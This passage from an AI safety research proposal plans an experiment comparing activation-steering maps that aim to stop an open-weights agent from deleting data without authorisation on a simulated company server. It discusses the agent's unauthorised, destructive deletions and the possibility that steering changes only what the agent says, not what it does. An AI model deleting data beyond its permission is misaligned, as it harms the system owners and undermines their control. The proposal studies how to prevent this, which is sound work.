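A direct test of the least-squares maps needs an environment that records the unwanted act itself. One option is a simulated company server on which an agent does maintenance work. Some tasks would tempt it to delete data without permission, and matching tasks would authorise the same deletion. A map that only makes the delete command rarer would do badly on the authorised tasks. The model must have open weights and commit the unwanted act often enough to measure, for example in 20% of unsteered rollouts.

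To label the steps, the researchers would replay each rollout several times from every decision point and count how often an unauthorised deletion comes next. They would record the activation just before the agent writes its command. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) supports this choice. Across three models and four families of tasks, it found that the strongest steering signals came from points where the model was about to produce the behaviour, not from text that already contained it. The fitting set and the held-out set should not share rollouts, because steps from the same rollout resemble each other. Some task types should stay out of the fitting set altogether. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly favours checking steering directions on varied, held-out interactions over narrow templates.

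The experiment would compare five maps at one layer: mean matching, MiMiC with a ridge penalty, LEACE, MidSteer, and the map that sets a component to a fixed value. Mean matching and MiMiC would use the same classifier as their gate, and the researchers would test both a hard gate and one that scales each move by the estimated probability. They would run every map at several strengths. They would also refit each map on steered rollouts, moving it only part of the way to the new fit.

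MiMiC moves different activations by different amounts, so a single random vector is not a fair control for it. The researchers could instead compute the move that a map would make for each activation and turn it by a fixed random rotation. Each activation would then move the same distance, but in an unrelated direction. Activations hardly vary along most random directions, so a second control should use a map fitted for some other concept, such as whether the task involves spreadsheets. The researchers could also test an unsteered agent with a clear written rule against unauthorised deletion, which would show whether steering is worth the extra effort.

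The main result would be the share of rollouts with at least one unauthorised deletion, reported alongside the success rates on ordinary tasks and on tasks with authorised deletions. It makes sense to compare the maps at equal task success, since a map can prevent deletions by making the agent useless. The researchers should score the agent's stated intentions separately from its commands, to detect a map that changes only what the agent says. At each step, they should also measure how far the mean and covariance of the steered activations are from their targets.

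Detecting a fall from 20% to 10% takes about 200 rollouts per condition, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of finding the effect. Telling two good maps apart takes far more, about 1,350 rollouts for each map if one leaves deletions in 10% of rollouts and the other in 7%.

The measurements at each step would help explain a failure. If the steered activations match their targets throughout and the agent still deletes the data, the later layers are using information that the map doesn't remove. If the match is good at the first step and then gets worse, feedback through the environment is the cause, and a controller that acts across steps would help the developer more than a better map.
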